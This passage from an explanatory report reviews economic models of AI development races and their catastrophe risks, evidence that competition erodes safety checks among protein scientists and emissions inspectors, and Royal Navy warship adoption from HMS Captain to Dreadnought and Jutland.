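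By then the chance that disaster has struck is between 13% and 39%. The prize never grew, so if both firms stop in year 10, each still has the half it started with. Both took a 39% risk of disaster and gained nothing, although they could see each other perfectly and neither made a mistake. Being able to see a rival stop limits how long the race lasts, but it can still continue long after both firms would have liked to stop.

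The limit also depends on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. If a technology stays dangerous after development stops, firms have a reason to stop only if the hazard rate is growing. A severe but steady danger doesn't slow them at all. Firms that already face a high risk of ruin have less future profit to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

### Late news and little trust

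Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping alone. Disaster is certain in that equilibrium, although there may be others in which both firms stop. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they continue past the upper bound for a time that shrinks with the delay.

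Their numerical example assumes a technology that would cause disaster after one year on average. A year of progress raises a firm's own profit by about 50% and lowers its rival's by about 25%, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. If the hazard rate were 55% a year instead of 100%, the threshold would fall to 6 years. In this model, unlike Tan's, a more dangerous technology makes cooperation easier, because a firm that stops can expect a rational rival to stop too.

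This depends on the rival being rational. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop, and news takes two years on average. In the same example there are three zones of trust:

- If each firm gives less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
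- Above about 17%, it can pay to stop first. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

Very little trust is enough here because continuing is so dangerous. The percentages would differ for a less dangerous technology, and they are not estimates for AI.

If firms distrust each other enough, a monitoring system that shows fairly quickly whether a rival has stopped racing could be worse than a slow one. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%. If it takes three years to find out whether the rival has stopped, waiting for proof is too dangerous, so the firms can still agree to stop on the same day. If it takes one year, waiting becomes attractive, so neither stops and both keep racing until they are ruined. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if it takes less than about seven months.

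*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a less demanding option than stopping forever. Firms can slow down, pause and restart, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety research does.

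Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. Suppose progress affects profits as in the last example, safety advances at half the speed of a firm that is racing, and the hazard rate is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Below 12.5% a year, two level firms will not keep pacing. Between 12.5% and 25%, they may race or pace. Above 25%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. These figures apply when firms respond only to the current state of the race. A moderate danger may therefore be the hardest to control, because it can ruin everyone within a couple of decades without being large enough to make any firm slow down.

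Pacing is also harder when firms can hide their progress. If a company develops a model internally for a year before releasing it, it can gain a year's lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain pacing at intermediate levels of danger only if this delay is short enough, but at high levels they can sustain it however long the delay is.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

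None of these models predicts how much time is lost to competition. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three AI labs are in a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The earlier a lab finishes, the better its odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

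The three labs get through the period in 18 months when they race. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set the share at the level best for them as a group.

| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
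| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap is so large because a racing lab requires a much larger reduction in hazard before it will accept a delay. Under a common rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by 0.25 percentage points, which is what they lose by waiting a month at an interest rate of 3% a year. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.75 points. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. It therefore accepts the month only if the hazard falls by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

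A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk far less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% and its two rivals can respond freely, the rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, finding that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may benefit. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small enough compared with what labs keep whether or not they win, one lab slowing down slightly makes its rivals speed up.

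These numbers describe a scenario and don't measure any real lab. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore only calculates how much a common rule would slow labs if they race this fast, and isn't evidence that they do. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but competition for the prize would explain less of the difference. If the takeoff period lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would lead labs to spend the assumed half of their computing power on capabilities.

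At 0.06%, the common rule is close to a complete halt in capability research. Labs in the model could accept this partly because their payoffs leave out income from customers. The version that allows at most a year's delay is closer to what companies or governments might agree to, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, because much of the benefit in this model comes from the later years of waiting.

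### Which results survive a change of assumptions?

Adding competitors increases the danger in every model here that varies their number, though for different reasons. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams make close finishes more likely. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra competitors shift resources towards speed. In the main version of Gan's model, they make each lab feel responsible for a smaller share of the danger. Gan also tried a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. Individual labs may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one lab to five.

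That doesn't settle whether governments should want fewer AI companies. These models leave out most of what competition does for customers, and the effect of giving companies more resources depends on how many there are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. Beyond the critical market size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

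Much of the apparent disagreement among the models about transparency comes from differences in what competitors can see. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery and colleagues, competitors can see how capable each of them is, so two firms can learn that they are nearly tied. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer to stop first, except where trust is low. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides know that neither can launch soon, but to start a sprint when one side sees the other getting close. In Gan's scenario, labs publish every capability finding immediately, so none can get ahead and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule.

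This suggests that companies should prove they have paused without revealing how close they are to the next breakthrough. That may be hard, since an inspector who checks that a company has stopped training will probably learn how far it got. The case for transparency is weaker the more a small lead matters, and weakest when the companies expect the first to finish to take everything.

Most of these models leave out losses that fall only on the company that causes the failure, and including them can change the result. In Tan's example, a company launches when AGI is worth $12.5 billion. If it also had to pay $50 billion after a failure, it would wait until AGI was worth $25 billion. If it had to pay $400 billion, twice the loss that each company would suffer, it would wait until AGI was worth $112.5 billion. Someone who counted both companies' losses would wait for the same value. Guaranteeing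 the second company 44% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan accepts that no company could put up enough money to cover the ruin of the world, and recommends liability mainly for disasters that people would survive.

A damaged reputation would have the same effect as liability. A company that expected to lose $50 billion in business after a failure would also wait until AGI was worth $25 billion. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, profits depend only on how advanced each firm's technology is, so a firm earns nothing extra for a more reliable product. If customers can tell which systems are reliable and will pay for them, these models overstate the pressure to rush. However, Askell and colleagues pointed out that buyers of complex AI systems often can't tell which ones are reliable.

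A company also has no reputational reason to avoid a disaster that would leave no customers to punish it. Reputation matters for smaller failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a leaked database, because the company at fault can lose business to a more careful rival. Most organisations that adopt AI are deciding about failures of that size, so the insurer's calculation is still the better guide for them.

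## Do people do less safety work when a rival is close?

Race models assume that people who fear losing will cut safety work, but few researchers have measured whether they do. The best evidence, none of which involves an AI company, comes from an online game, an archive of protein structures and car inspections in New York.

### A race in an online experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. A player who won or tied could still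 suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Some risk could be worth taking even when the maximum risk is 90%. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything, which averages out to about 99 points. The player who always chooses Safe gets about 9.

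The researchers had registered two main predictions before they collected any data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data supported neither. The researchers added the 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others did. (A chart caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, judging by the regression estimates.)

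The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe when they were falling behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead lowered a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%.

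These findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. Anyone who tests enough patterns will find some that arose by chance, since about one in twenty tests of an effect that doesn't exist will pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. To rule this out, researchers would have to predict the pattern in advance and find it again in new data.

The result for race position is the least certain. It barely passes the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and fails if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this could hide a real effect of falling behind, because reckless players tend to pull ahead. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the 65% shrinks to about 57%,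 and neither the opponent's last choice nor race position quite reaches the threshold.

The rules of the game may also explain part of the pattern. Setbacks hit only players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payment at no risk. A company that trails in AI isn't protected this way, because its faulty product can still do damage. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. And since everyone in the experiment had a rival, it can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

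### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and adjust a computer model until it fits the results. They could always spend longer improving the crystals or the model, but another team might then publish first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how the fear of being beaten to publication affects the quality of the work. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that teams that lose such a race get 21% fewer citations, so the winner gets more of the credit but far from all of it.

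The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, scores every structure on how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside, and how many of the protein's joints bend at unlikely angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined the three scores into one index.

Competition was harder to measure, because nobody recorded how worried each team was about rivals. Hill and Stein used facts known before a project began, such as the species, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the structure. They expected the proteins with the highest predicted citations to attract the most teams, and the archive's dates supported this. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely than those at the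 10th to end in a race between two teams, though only about one in ten of the higher-ranked proteins did.

Among 16,215 protein structures from university and company scientists, teams finished the promising ones about two and a half months (11%) sooner than less promising ones. Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

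Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because promising proteins are harder to work on. They controlled for protein size, because large proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Size explained a lot of the variation in quality, but controlling for it shrank the gap by only about 10%.

Hill and Stein also compared these scientists with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, which aim to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. Both did equally good work on the least promising proteins. The groups' quality was lower on promising proteins, which may be harder to work on, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 of the other scientists' decline to competition. They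 consider this a cautious estimate, since the publicly funded groups may feel some competition too.

Structures that ended up in a race took five months less to finish than the others but were of almost the same quality, which fits the main finding less well. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the races they fear, most of which never happen, so recorded races are a poor measure of pressure. That is plausible, but it means the main finding depends on using a protein's promise as a stand-in for scientists' fear of a race.

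In a survey experiment, researchers in several fields of science imagined working on a project, with the amount of competition they should expect varied at random. Those told to expect a lot said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is the most direct evidence that the threat of a rival reduces checking, although it records what people said they would do rather than what they did.

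The main cost of haste was financial, because later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, and point out that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. A poor structure could still hold others back until someone improved it. About 35% of the structures from competing scientists were too blurred to meet a common standard for designing drugs, though haste wasn't the only cause.

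### Inspectors who compete for customers

Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the problem if testers compete too. New York State requires emissions tests for cars, and private garages do the tests at a price the state sets. Drivers choose the garage, and they want to pass. A garage that fails a car risks losing years of repair work, because owners whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the next year.

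Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and allowed for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each extra rival led to a pass for a little over one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival probably had about three times the average effect. Over the four years, local competition accounted for at least 39,000 extra passes.

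Stations with many neighbours might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues also checked cases where competition should matter little or not at all. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, were no more lenient when they had more rivals nearby. Nor did rivals make stations more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to shop around.

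The most telling result is that each extra rival raised the pass rate of cars from model years 1996 to 2000 by about 0.25 points but had almost no effect on newer cars. The older cars were easier to cheat with. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes before a test, but this also resets some of its internal monitors, leaving them unready, and the test allowed two unready monitors in the older cars but only one in the newer ones.

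New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Yet new stations without a rival nearby were stricter than average, so they weren't simply run by less honest people. Bennett and colleagues don't consider causation proven, because garages choose where to open, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these patterns.

Competition was probably not the main source of leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, which estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should have failed passed through fraud. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A station with no nearby rivals still depends on income from the drivers whose cars it tests, so removing competition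 would leave much of the problem in place.

The same thing can happen with more sophisticated customers. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Becker and Milbourn of the agencies that rate how safe bonds are. The companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. When a third agency entered the market, ratings went up and became less informative.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found carmakers cheated more where competition was fiercer. The study compared carmakers' emissions with the strictness of standards and the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead.

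### When competition improves quality

Competition often makes products better. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that firms in competitive markets risk losing customers if their deliveries are late, their service is inconvenient or, in health care, their patients do badly. Their clearest example is a 2009 study by Olivares and Cachon of General Motors dealers in isolated American towns. Dealers with more competitors offered better service, measured by how many cars they kept in stock, and each additional competitor, up to the eighth, improved it a little further. Studies of other retailers and of factories found that competition had the opposite effect on stock.

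Competition in both markets gave customers more of something they wanted and could see they were getting. Car buyers wanted a dealer to have a particular model, and New York's drivers wanted to pass the emissions test, whether or not their cars were clean. Competition should therefore make a product safer mainly when buyers can recognise safety and would be harmed without it.

Companies do not necessarily become careful when they stop competing. In 2019 the European Commission accused BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen of agreeing to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The technology needs a tank of fluid that takes up boot space, and the companies had coordinated to keep the tanks small. If one of them had been free to win customers with a cleaner car, the others might have had to follow. An agreement between AI companies could likewise set a low standard of testing as easily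 as a high one, unless someone outside the industry checks it.

### What carries over to AI organisations

Like the New York driver, an AI company that hires an outside evaluator chooses the tester, pays for the test and wants a good result. If many evaluators depended on such contracts, the newest ones, with few clients, would probably be the most tempted to go easy. They could do so most easily in judgements that nobody can check, such as how long to keep trying to break a safeguard.

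The comparison is imperfect because a driver only needs the certificate, while an AI company may want an evaluation that its customers believe. An evaluator known for leniency couldn't provide one. That gives evaluators a reason to be strict, but it may not be enough. Bond issuers also needed investors to trust their ratings, and ratings still became less informative when competition increased.

The work on proteins is the better guide to testing inside a company. It suggests that people may cut back on checks because they fear a rival, even if none is close, and that they are most likely to do so on the most important projects. An AI company might therefore test its most important model under the greatest time pressure. But another team can redo a rushed protein structure for $120,000, while AI companies have far more to gain from coming first and far more to lose from a serious failure.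 These studies can't show whether the gain or the risk matters more to AI companies. It is reasonable to expect the companies to take somewhat less care, but there is no basis for applying the 0.4 standard deviations, or any other figure here, to AI.

Experts are more worried than these modest effects would suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave an average estimate of 16.6% for the chance that competitive dynamics will cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and organisations carry on as they are. A catastrophe means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their estimate is an opinion, but it doesn't contradict the effects measured for proteins and cars, because a small drop in the quality of testing matters much more if a single missed fault could harm millions of people.

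## How did navies test and adopt warships when fleets became obsolete within years?

In 1858 France began work on the Gloire, the first ironclad battleship meant for the open sea. Britain had by far the largest fleet of wooden battleships and so had the most to lose. The Royal Navy responded the next year with HMS Warrior, which was bigger and faster and had an iron hull, while the Gloire had iron plates over a wooden one. By the end of the 1860s Britain was ahead in ironclads as well.

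Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of the navy's ship design, argued in 1858 that Britain had so many warships that it gained nothing from introducing an expensive new type. It should wait until a foreign power built one, and would then have to follow. Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, discusses an article by the historian John Brooks, who thinks the Admiralty, which ran the navy, generally kept to this policy until 1905.

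Britain could safely follow the policy because its yards built battleships faster and more cheaply than anyone else's, and its existing fleet was so large that one or two better foreign ships could not win a war. France would have needed years to build enough ironclads to challenge the whole fleet, which gave Britain time to learn from the French ship and build a better one. A country with slower yards or a smaller fleet could not have done this. Even Britain had to keep ordering ships in quiet years so that its yards would keep the workers and equipment they needed to respond quickly.

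A navy that let a rival build a new type of warship first did not have to pay for the first experiment, but it still did not know whether its own version was sound. In the 1860s and 1870s the Admiralty built many of its ironclads with only one or two ships to a design, because nobody yet knew which combination of guns, armour, engines and sails would work.

### The loss of HMS Captain

Cowper Coles, a naval captain and inventor, wanted to put heavy guns in revolving turrets. A turret works best on a ship with low sides and nothing on deck to block its aim. But the steam engines of the 1860s burned too much coal for long voyages, so an ocean-going warship still needed tall masts and sails. Combining low sides with tall masts was dangerous, because wind on the sails tilts a ship and the edge of a low deck goes under water sooner.

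The Admiralty first built its own turret ship, HMS Monarch, whose deck stood 14 feet above the water. Coles objected that the design gave up some of the chief merits of his turret system. Newspapers and members of Parliament took his side, and the Admiralty let him build a second ship, HMS Captain, with the private shipbuilder Laird. The plans put Captain's deck 8 feet above the water, but it stood at 6 feet 6 inches when Laird launched the ship.

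Captain made two successful cruises in 1870. On the night of 6 September it was sailing off Cape Finisterre, Spain, with a squadron that included Monarch. It capsized in a storm soon after midnight, killing nearly 500 people. *The loss of HMS Captain in 1870*, on pdavis.nl, calls the storm moderate and says it gave the other ships no trouble. The dead included Coles and a son of Hugh Childers, who as First Lord of the Admiralty was the minister responsible for the navy.

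According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), the force pushing a ship upright normally grows as the ship leans over, until the edge of the deck goes under water, and then shrinks. Captain reached that point at about 14 degrees, while Monarch's righting force kept growing until about 40 degrees.

The navy could have known this in time. The Earl of Camperdown told the House of Lords in June 1871 that Laird had asked in February 1870 for an experiment to find the ship's centre of gravity (Hansard). The Chief Constructor, Edward Reed, put it off until after the steam trials. Engineers did the experiment at Portsmouth shortly before Captain's last voyage, by tilting the ship and measuring how it responded. They finished the stability calculations within a month, but Captain had already left.

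Getting the results earlier might not have saved the ship. Laird said that the measurements almost exactly matched his own estimate and that the final calculations would not have made him doubt that Captain was fit for sea. Nobody had set a minimum level of stability in advance, so the results could not show that the ship had failed. Designers adopted stricter stability standards after the loss, and Naval Gazing traces today's rules to them.

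The court martial found that the navy had built Captain "in deference to public opinion" and against the views of Reed's department. It is less clear how strongly the department had warned anyone. The Duke of Somerset, First Lord until 1866, told the Lords that Reed and his superior, Sir Spencer Robinson, had warned him for years that a ship with low sides and tall masts would not be safe. But Robinson also said that neither of them thought Captain itself unsafe for a trial "if properly handled", and when the department examined the original plans, it reported no lack of stability. The experts had therefore warned much more strongly about this type of ship than about Captain itself. Childers later complained that they had never told him plainly that Captain should stay in port.

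The Earl of Lauderdale told the Lords that an insurance office had refused to insure an officer's life for £1,000 when it learned that he served in an ironclad.

The pressure to adopt HMS Captain came from an inventor and his supporters in Britain. No rival had a fleet of ocean-going turret ships that Britain needed to match, so the navy was not forced to adopt the ship. It could easily have waited for the missing calculation, which took less than a month. As with the Osprey, officials could have removed the pressure without asking any other country to slow down.

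Lauderdale still thought the experiment had been worth making, because sailors "would not believe in words". Somerset said that if Captain had survived the storm, people would have called it one of the finest ships in the world, and that if an earlier Admiralty had been less stubborn, the navy might have owned eight or ten of them. Two good cruises had not revealed the fault, but building only one ship limited the loss.

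### Why the all-big-gun battleship was coming anyway

By the 1890s most navies had settled on a standard battleship with four 12-inch guns and a larger number of lighter ones that fired faster. In 1894 Japan beat China at the Yalu River in a battle fought mostly at about 2,200 yards, a range at which light guns could hit often. As torpedoes improved, admirals wanted to fight from further away. In 1903 the US Navy ordered a torpedo effective at 4,000 yards, and in August 1904 Russian and Japanese battleships hit each other with 12-inch shells at about 14,000 yards. Heavy guns were also catching up with light ones in rate of fire. A 12-inch gun could fire once every four minutes in 1895 and twice a minute by 1902.

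Designers in several countries concluded that a battleship should carry as many of the heaviest guns as possible and very few of intermediate size. War games at the US Naval War College suggested that such a ship would equal three or more conventional battleships. Japan started building the hull of the Satsuma in May 1905. The design called for twelve 12-inch guns, but Japan could obtain only four and used 10-inch guns in the other positions. The US Congress authorised the South Carolina class, two ships with eight 12-inch guns each, in March 1905, but their builders did not start until December 1906.

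In October 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the Royal Navy. He persuaded the Board of Admiralty that the next battleship should have 12-inch guns throughout and a speed of 21 knots, two or three knots faster than existing battleships. After the Board agreed, he convened a Committee on Designs in January 1905, appointed all of its members and chaired it himself. The committee protected Fisher from criticism, but it could consider only options the Admiralty had already chosen, so it could not have advised him against the whole idea.

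It did useful work within those limits. It compared arrangements of the guns and added internal walls to shield the ammunition from underwater explosions, because similar walls seemed to have saved a Russian battleship hit by a torpedo. To offset their weight, it made the waterline armour an inch thinner.

It also chose steam turbines, which no battleship had used before. They were the boldest part of the design and also the best tested. Charles Parsons had invented his turbine in 1884 and demonstrated it in 1897 in the Turbinia, a yacht that reached 34 knots. The navy then tried turbines in two destroyers, and shipping companies put them in small passenger ships. By 1905 engineers had two decades of experience with turbines, although nobody had built them on this scale. The engineers also tested scale models of the hull in a water tank and went through seven versions before settling on one.

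### Fourteen months

Portsmouth Dockyard laid down HMS Dreadnought on 2 October 1905 and launched it in February 1906. The ship began sea trials that October and joined the fleet on 2 December, 14 months after work on the hull began. A large warship normally took about two years. The builders saved time by using a simple internal structure and a small range of standard steel plates.

The yard also seems to have used parts meant for other ships. Ross cites Sir William White, a former head of naval design, who complained in 1906 that the yard could keep to the schedule only by using parts the navy had ordered and paid for under earlier budgets. White thought this disrupted other work, hid the true cost, and set a pace nobody could repeat. White opposed Fisher, so he had reason to put it strongly, but British yards did return to their normal building speed.

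The navy had in effect chosen the Dreadnought type for its next large ships long before HMS Dreadnought's trials began in October 1906. According to Ross, a committee of Fisher's supporters recommended in January, before Dreadnought was afloat, that every large armoured ship in the next programme be of that type. The government agreed to put off the vote on new ships until about June, presumably to learn from the trials, but they had not begun by then. The trials could still change the details of the next ships, but not the choice of type. Histories of the ship often report that the Admiralty held back orders for any others until the trials were finished, because the design was experimental. The dates support this only for battleships. Builders laid down the next one, HMS Bellerophon, on 3 December 1906, the day after Dreadnought joined the fleet.

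The navy began building its most radical ships before it had tested Dreadnought. The same budget that paid for Dreadnought also paid for three ships of the Invincible class, later known as battlecruisers. These were as big as battleships and carried eight 12-inch guns, but had less armour so that they could reach 25 knots. Their builders laid them down in February, March and April 1906, six to eight months before Dreadnought's trials. They relied on the same new combination of turbines and heavy guns, and had less protection if the theory behind them was wrong.

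### What the trials found, and what they could not

On 9 October 1906 Dreadnought reached 21.6 knots, slightly more than its designers had promised, which settled doubts about its turbines. Gun trials in December showed that the designers had underestimated how hard it would be for the crew to take some of the light guns off the deck each day and put them back at night. The navy moved three of these guns to the turret roofs and later removed others. The mast with the main lookout post stood behind the front funnel, so smoke and heat reached the lookouts. The designers put the mast in front of the funnel on Bellerophon.

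Early in 1907, Captain Reginald Bacon took Dreadnought across the Atlantic and back for a longer trial and reported that it was a great success. He was probably right, but he had sat on the design committee, so he was judging his own work.

A calculation on paper would have shown one of the ship's worst faults without a trial. With a full load of coal and stores, the ship sat so low that its thickest belt of armour was entirely under water. The head of naval design had wanted to avoid this, yet the next three designs had the same fault. Few critics dwelt on it because the ship was so impressive in other ways.

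The trials also could not show how the ship would do in battle. To hit a moving target from a moving deck 10,000 yards away, gunners had to predict where the target would be when the shell landed, and peacetime target practice was a poor imitation of that. Dreadnought's war service did not show it either. The ship was in dock for repairs and alterations during the war's only battle between large dreadnought fleets, and its one notable success in action was ramming and sinking a submarine in 1915.

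### How Germany responded

Germany laid down no battleships for almost two years after August 1905, while its navy decided what to do. Though forced to build the new type, the navy adopted the all-big-gun layout but chose to leave many of the other novelties for later. The four ships of the Nassau class, begun in 1907, kept the 11-inch guns and the older kind of steam engine that the navy knew well. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal between the Baltic and the North Sea for bigger ships, and that work lasted until 1914.

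British secrecy led Germany to expect that the Invincibles would carry much lighter guns than they did, so it made the expensive mistake of building the Blücher, a large cruiser with 8.2-inch guns, to match them. British battlecruisers sank the Blücher at the Dogger Bank in 1915.

Britain made the opposite mistake in 1909, when ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster than it admitted. The government doubled its shipbuilding programme, ordering eight battleships and battlecruisers in a single year, but the extra German ships never appeared. A rumour about a rival was enough to make Britain rush, as it could be for a company in the insurance example.

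Britain kept its naval lead after Dreadnought, but it had to pay for new ships to do so, because Dreadnought devalued dozens of older British battleships along with everyone else's. Critics have accused Fisher of throwing the lead away for this reason. By August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Dreadnought itself was outclassed by newer battleships within five years.

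Brooks thinks Fisher should have kept to the old policy, because a few more battleships of the older type would have left Britain just as safe and delayed the next round of the naval race. Ross replies that Brooks hardly mentions the battlecruisers, which Fisher really wanted. In Ross's account, Fisher hoped to replace battleships altogether with submarines near home and fast, powerful cruisers further away, and meant Dreadnought mainly to demonstrate turbines and uniform heavy guns. He had it built at Portsmouth because he knew the yard and could hurry the work there.

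The hurry then worked against him. The first battlecruiser was not ready for trials until the autumn of 1908, two years after Dreadnought. During those two years, the Admiralty had to order several ships a year with results only from Dreadnought, and it mostly ordered ships of that type. The public had also heard a great deal about Dreadnought and very little about the battlecruiser meant to succeed it. The navy adopted the type it happened to finish first, without ever really comparing the two.

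Ross is speculating about some of Fisher's motives, and Fisher's letters support several interpretations. Still, it is hard to call Britain's decision forced; it was closer to pre-emption. Japan was an ally, war with the United States was unlikely, and neither country's new ships entered service until 1910. Britain could have waited for a real threat and had its own ships at sea two years later. Germany had much less choice, because after 1906 any battleship it built to the older design would have been out of date before it was finished.

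Politics might not have allowed Fisher to wait. When the government dropped one battleship from its programme in July 1906, there was an outcry in both Houses of Parliament, although the navy was well ahead of its rivals. A navy may have years to spare and still be unable to wait if the public doesn't believe it has them.

### Three explosions at Jutland

Battlecruisers' thin armour made sense if they could hit an enemy from too far away for the enemy to hit back. That required an instrument to predict the target's movements, and in 1905 Fisher believed the inventor Arthur Pollen was about to supply one. The navy had already been building battlecruisers for years when it eventually chose a rival device, which was cheaper but worked less well during rapid changes of course.

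On 31 May 1916 Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty led six British battlecruisers against five German ones in the opening phase of the Battle of Jutland. His larger guns outranged the German guns by several thousand yards, but he came well within German range before opening fire. Wavell Room's *Reflections on the Battle of Jutland* (2019), by a retired US Air Force officer, cites the historian John Campbell's estimate that the Germans scored 44 hits in this phase and Beatty's battlecruisers 17. HMS Indefatigable and HMS Queen Mary blew up, as did HMS Invincible, which joined the battle later. Each sank after only a few hits, and more than 3,300 men died in the three ships.

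Sailors and historians have argued about the cause ever since. Beatty and his officers blamed thin armour. Nicholas Lambert (1998), in *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, observes that weak armour is about the only point on which nearly all authorities agree. But weak armour explains only how a shell could get in, not why one shell could destroy a ship of roughly 20,000 tons or more in seconds.

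A second explanation is the propellant, the explosive that drives a shell out of the gun. The British used cordite, which caught fire easily and became less stable with age, and packed it in silk bags. German propellant was slower to ignite and came largely in brass cases. At the Dogger Bank in January 1915, a British shell started a fire in the turrets of the German battlecruiser Seydlitz that killed more than a hundred men, but the ship's magazine, the armoured room that held its ammunition, did not explode.

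Lambert put most of the blame on the crews' habits. The navy believed that the side that fired fastest at the start would win, and captains had permission to carry far more ammunition than their ships were designed for. The magazines couldn't hold it all, so men stacked bags of cordite in the turrets and the passages below, where a fire could spread from bag to bag. Senior officers knew and seem to have accepted the risk in return for a higher rate of fire.

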